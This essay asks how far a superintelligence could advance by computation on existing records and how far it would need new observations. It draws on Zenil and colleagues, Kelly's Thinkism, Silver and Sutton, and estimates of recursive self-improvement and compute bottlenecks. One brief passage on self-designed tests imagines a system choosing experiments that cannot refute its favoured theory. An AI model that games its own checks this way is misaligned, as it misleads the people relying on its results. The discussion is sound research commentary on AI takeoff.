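A superintelligence, a system that reasons far better than any person, could learn more from existing records than people have. How much it would still have to observe depends on the question it is trying to answer.

| What it wants to know | Could more computing replace observation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | Yes, apart from what its axioms leave open | The answers follow from axioms and definitions it can store |
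| Consequences of known laws | Often, if the calculation is feasible | The laws give an answer only for known starting conditions |
| Unknown laws and constants | Only if existing records favour one candidate over its rivals | Rival theories may predict the same records |
| The present state of the world | Only the parts that old records still predict | Small errors grow, and some events are random |
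| What particular people want or have experienced | Partly | Some of the answer exists only in those people |

Many practical questions belong in several rows. Whether a drug will help a particular patient depends partly on chemistry that a large enough computer could calculate, but also on biology that nobody has discovered yet and on the current state of the patient's liver. The patient then has to decide which side effects are worth putting up with.

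A question can also move from one row to another. Physicists once could only measure the proton's mass, but now they can calculate it from a few other measured masses. Their standard theory of particles still contains about 20 numbers they must measure. A deeper theory might determine those numbers, and a good enough reasoner might find that theory without new data, but only if existing measurements gave some reason to prefer it.

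### Imitating oneself

A system with plenty of computing power could train its own successor, but this closed loop can't add information about the world. More basically, Zenil and colleagues argue that nothing would make a successor improve if it were trained only to imitate.

Let Q be the probabilities that the current model gives to its possible outputs, and R those of its successor. If the successor trains on the current model's outputs, its average surprise is

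E[log₂ 1/R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The last term is the number of extra bits the successor uses because it differs from its predecessor. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

The bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, but suppose a model puts the chance of heads at 80%. A successor trained on the model's simulated tosses has an average surprise of 0.72 bits on those tosses if it also predicts 80%. Moving to the correct 90% would raise its average surprise to 0.79 bits, so training would push it back towards 80%.

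Zenil and colleagues conclude that when a self-trained model improves, something other than imitation must be responsible, such as a search, a filter or a proof checker. Sharpening fits this account. It trains a model towards its own most common answer instead of copying its answers in their original proportions, and the model's scores can rise for a while.

They also ask how much outside data a loop needs. Suppose each round mixes a share α of the true distribution P into the training target:

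Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. If the share of real data is a half in the first round, then a third, a quarter and so on, only about 1% of the original error is left after a hundred rounds. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error never goes away, and the model of the coin ends up at 85%. The share of real data can therefore shrink towards nothing without doing harm, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. (With finite samples, their guarantee also requires the number of real examples per round to keep growing, so a tiny share may still be a lot of data.)

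### What fits in the budget

None of this means that computing on fixed data is useless. Zenil and colleagues imagine a stored list of *n* digits, all zeros except for a single 1 in a random position. The list determines the position completely. But someone who has had time to inspect only *b* of the digits has, on average, this much information about it:

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

For a list of 1,024 digits, the total is 10 bits. Inspecting 100 digits yields about 1.1 bits, inspecting 512 yields 5.5, and inspecting 1,023 yields all 10, even though the list never changes and no data arrives from outside.

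More generally, they define the accessible information for a given budget as the most that any procedure within that budget can extract. It can rise with the budget but can't exceed the limit set by the data processing inequality. The definition resembles Xu and colleagues' usable information and seems to have the same loophole, since a procedure within the budget may have a secret key built in.

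Zenil and colleagues tested how well different methods could predict the output of 48 hidden short programs. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a program's output and had to predict the next 64. One method took all the programs on a list of 11,250 that were compatible with the first 16 bits and averaged their predictions, which got 75% of the bits right. A small transformer trained on the same 16 bits got 54%, hardly better than chance. Another search method identified 18 of the 48 programs exactly, while the transformer identified none.

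Part of the search methods' advantage over the transformer came from knowledge that the researchers had supplied, because only the search methods started with a list that contained the right answer. Favouring shorter programs also did worse here than treating all the compatible ones equally, which counts slightly against the paper's recommendation to look for short explanations.

In their other experiment, the checked loop found all 48 hidden programs by choosing which bits to observe. It started with eight bits of output, then queried the later bits on which its best candidate programs differed most. Eight bits and about five of these queries worked better than 16 consecutive bits. When the queried bits came from random positions instead, the system found 42 of the programs and took longer. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that a better reasoner could need fewer observations if it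 chose them well.

### No people, or no world?

Zenil and colleagues distinguish working without people from working without outside information, which discussions of self-improving AI often treat as the same thing. A laboratory in which robots run the experiments uses no human labour, but its measurements can still prove the system's theories wrong. A model that writes its own training material and marks its own answers might need a thousand engineers to maintain it, yet receive no outside information that could correct its errors.

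A system's success on a test is harder to interpret when the system also designed the test. The rules of chess stay the same however strong the player becomes, but a system investigating an unfamiliar disease has to decide what to measure and what would count as success. Zenil and colleagues warn that it might choose experiments that can't refute its favourite theory. Taking more measurements wouldn't help if they all came from such experiments.

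Asking a different model for a second opinion may not help much either. When Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on simple sequences of digits, the models tended to deviate in similar directions from what any mixture of simple programs would predict. The average correlation between these deviations was 0.47 for models from the same family and 0.29 for models from different families. The researchers chose this test after seeing the result of another, so this is only weak evidence that models share blind spots.

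*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that try to improve themselves and finds that models which only criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, relies on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. A benchmark stored on the system's disk adds no new observations, but it records what somebody wanted the system to be good at.

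### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the best-known argument that intelligence isn't enough. Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It then orders proteins by email, and two days later they assemble themselves into a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. Kelly instead predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such a machine appears.

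Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems. Kelly argues that no one, however clever, could learn how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data". Computer simulations can run faster than life, but somebody has to test them against real cells, which grow at their own pace. In a later Technium essay, Kelly listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems as one of five assumptions that he said had no evidence.

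Some of Kelly's argument has not held up. The scenario Kelly mocked included protein design, and general-purpose models can now do a fair amount of that on a computer, though most of their designs still fail in the laboratory. Kelly also claims that without a particle collider even vastly smarter physicists "will know nothing new", but Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit contradicts this.

The argument about time is better. Suppose a medical project takes ten rounds, each with a month of thinking and three months of waiting for cells to grow, for a total of 40 months. Instant thinking would only cut that to 30 months. But if better thinking also reduced the number of rounds to three, the project would take nine months. Most of the time a superintelligence saved would therefore come from needing fewer experiments, and Kelly doesn't say how many it could avoid.

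*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is far more optimistic about speed. It reports that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people, it argues, research effort will grow fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. In the medical example, a tenfold speed-up would leave four months, enough time for only one experiment. Finishing that quickly might be possible if existing data already contain most of the answer, or if a laboratory can run all ten experiments at once, but it looks much harder if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

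Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence would need very few observations assumes a nearly ideal reasoner, and today's models fall short of that. Zenil and colleagues compared their 26 models with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often the digits have appeared so far. A reasoner that averages over many theories and gives this counting method a tenth of the weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. On the sequence each model handled worst, the best model was 4.5 bits behind after 24 digits, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. However, the test didn't let the models reason before answering.

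### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree with Kelly that reading isn't enough, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They think human data are running out as a source of progress, and that AI systems will become superhuman by acting in the world and learning from the results. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said giving a machine what people already know doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

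Silver and Sutton argue mainly from history. An AI system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They say that people had to test their ideas against the world to get past each of these ways of thinking. Without such tests, they write, a system would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

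They also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of a plan before anyone has tried it. A system trained that way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer rewards based on what happens, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

Silver and Sutton use "experience" for two different things. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton count this as experience, but the checker is a program that the system could store, so AlphaProof's success is evidence for what computing can do. Heart-rate data, by contrast, has to be measured from a person. AlphaProof could make a hundred million attempts because each one is quick and needs only a computer, whereas a sleep study takes a night and needs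 a volunteer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended real problems. They expect newer agents to do so soon because these agents can operate computers and instruments. That is plausible, but the agents will learn more slowly wherever results take longer to arrive.

### Chips or ideas?

AI research is unusual among sciences because most of its experiments are computations. When a company trains a model on stored text and tests it on stored questions, the program and the data determine the result. Nobody can predict the result without doing most of the computation, but the experiment adds no new observations. So if experiments limit how fast AI can improve AI, the main shortage is of chips and electricity.

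There is good evidence that AI already does much of the other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this overstates the gain in productivity. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

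Speeding up researchers doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI has made engineering at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Anthropic says that progress at scale depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly.

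The disagreement is about whether more thinking can make up for fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to the limited data available and gets opposite answers. In its basic model, labour and computing are good substitutes, so a company with a vast supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up its research on the same chips. The other model accounts for experiments on the largest systems needing more and more computing. In that model, extra researchers add little once all the chips are in use. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. The agents' failure to transfer their method cleanly is weak evidence that small experiments sometimes can't.

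In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. They also estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, each extra point on a standard index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the gain at roughly 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, but they say it has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off.

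Other work doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, lists data, computing and experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of computing for experiments could slow progress, but doesn't model this.

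Even runaway AI progress might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while a lack of data holds it back at other valuable work. Such a system might redesign itself many times without learning anything new about how cells age.

### What Maria wants for dinner

Suppose Maria orders dinner every night from a restaurant with eight dishes. Someone who knows nothing about her has three bits of uncertainty about tonight's order. Her past orders show that she has noodles half the time, curry a quarter of the time and soup a quarter of the time. Knowing this reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 bits.

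A better analyst notices that she has noodles exactly every second night. She had noodles last night, so tonight she will have curry or soup, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The archive already contained this pattern, so finding it took only computation.

If nothing else in the archive bears on whether she will choose curry or soup, no further analysis can remove that last bit of uncertainty. Her choice may depend on what she ate for lunch, or on her mood. A complete scan of her brain might settle it, but the scan would itself be a new observation, and would require collecting far more data than asking her.

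Silver and Sutton use a similar case to explain why they count people as part of a system's environment. An expert can judge a cake recipe in advance, but the person who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good. In their proposal, a user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system chooses signals to measure, such as heart rate and sleep. The system then adjusts that choice according to how satisfied the user is. They expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

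The amount of outside data needed could be small. If all eight billion people answered a hundred yes-or-no questions about what they want, the answers would fit into about 100 gigabytes. But a machine that held every book ever written couldn't work out those answers, and many of them would be out of date within a year.

If asked, Maria may say she wants soup and then regret it, so what she does is useful evidence too. On unfamiliar matters, such as whether to accept a risky new treatment, she may have no settled preference until someone explains the choice to her. Until then, a computer has no preference to find, and how she is asked may affect what she decides.

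Memories can also disappear. If the only trace of a conversation in 1960 is in one woman's memory, a researcher has to ask her about it while she is alive. After she dies, a better computer or instrument is unlikely to recover what was said.

### Cheaper to look

Observation can be useful even when computation could give the same answer. Someone who wants to factor the product of two 500-digit primes could in principle do it alone, but the person who picked the primes can supply one of them in about 1,660 bits, and a single division then gives the other. A thermometer outside the window also measures the current temperature more accurately than a supercomputer can predict it from last week's weather.

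A sensible system would choose between calculation and measurement by which removed the uncertainty more cheaply. As computing gets cheaper, it should calculate some things that people now measure, as chemists already do with simple molecules. If robots made laboratory work very cheap, it might do the reverse.

The same reasoning applies to what people have already written. A mathematics library is largely stored computation. Like a string with great logical depth, it is valuable for the work it saves. A superintelligence might be able to prove every theorem in the library itself, but reading a proof takes far less work than finding one. When Claude wrote out a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean, it could follow Wiles's argument instead of searching for its own.

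A superintelligence could not use computation to replace some records of past observations. A ship's log from 1850 may contain the only air-pressure readings from that part of the ocean that year. Nobody can take those readings again, and later weather has scrambled whatever traces the conditions left. Even if computing power became almost unlimited, the log would be as valuable to a superintelligence as before, whereas a mathematics library would lose most of its value because the superintelligence could work out the results itself.

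### Making its own observations

A superintelligence could collect its own data. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that monitor sensors, point telescopes and run laboratory experiments. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptical that runaway self-improvement is near, agree that a more capable system could design better experiments and build better instruments. Those would give it better evidence, which could make it more capable still.

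The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the data processing inequality will keep machines dependent on people, because the outside source it requires need not be human. The reply also weakens Kelly's conclusion that readers "can relax", because having to run experiments may slow a system down without stopping it.

Collecting data would still take materials, energy and time. Even a superintelligence would need five years to run a trial that follows patients for five years. Some data would also have to come from people, who can refuse to answer or give misleading answers. A machine with access to Maria's kitchen camera could find out what she ate without her help, but it would probably have to ask her why she chose it.
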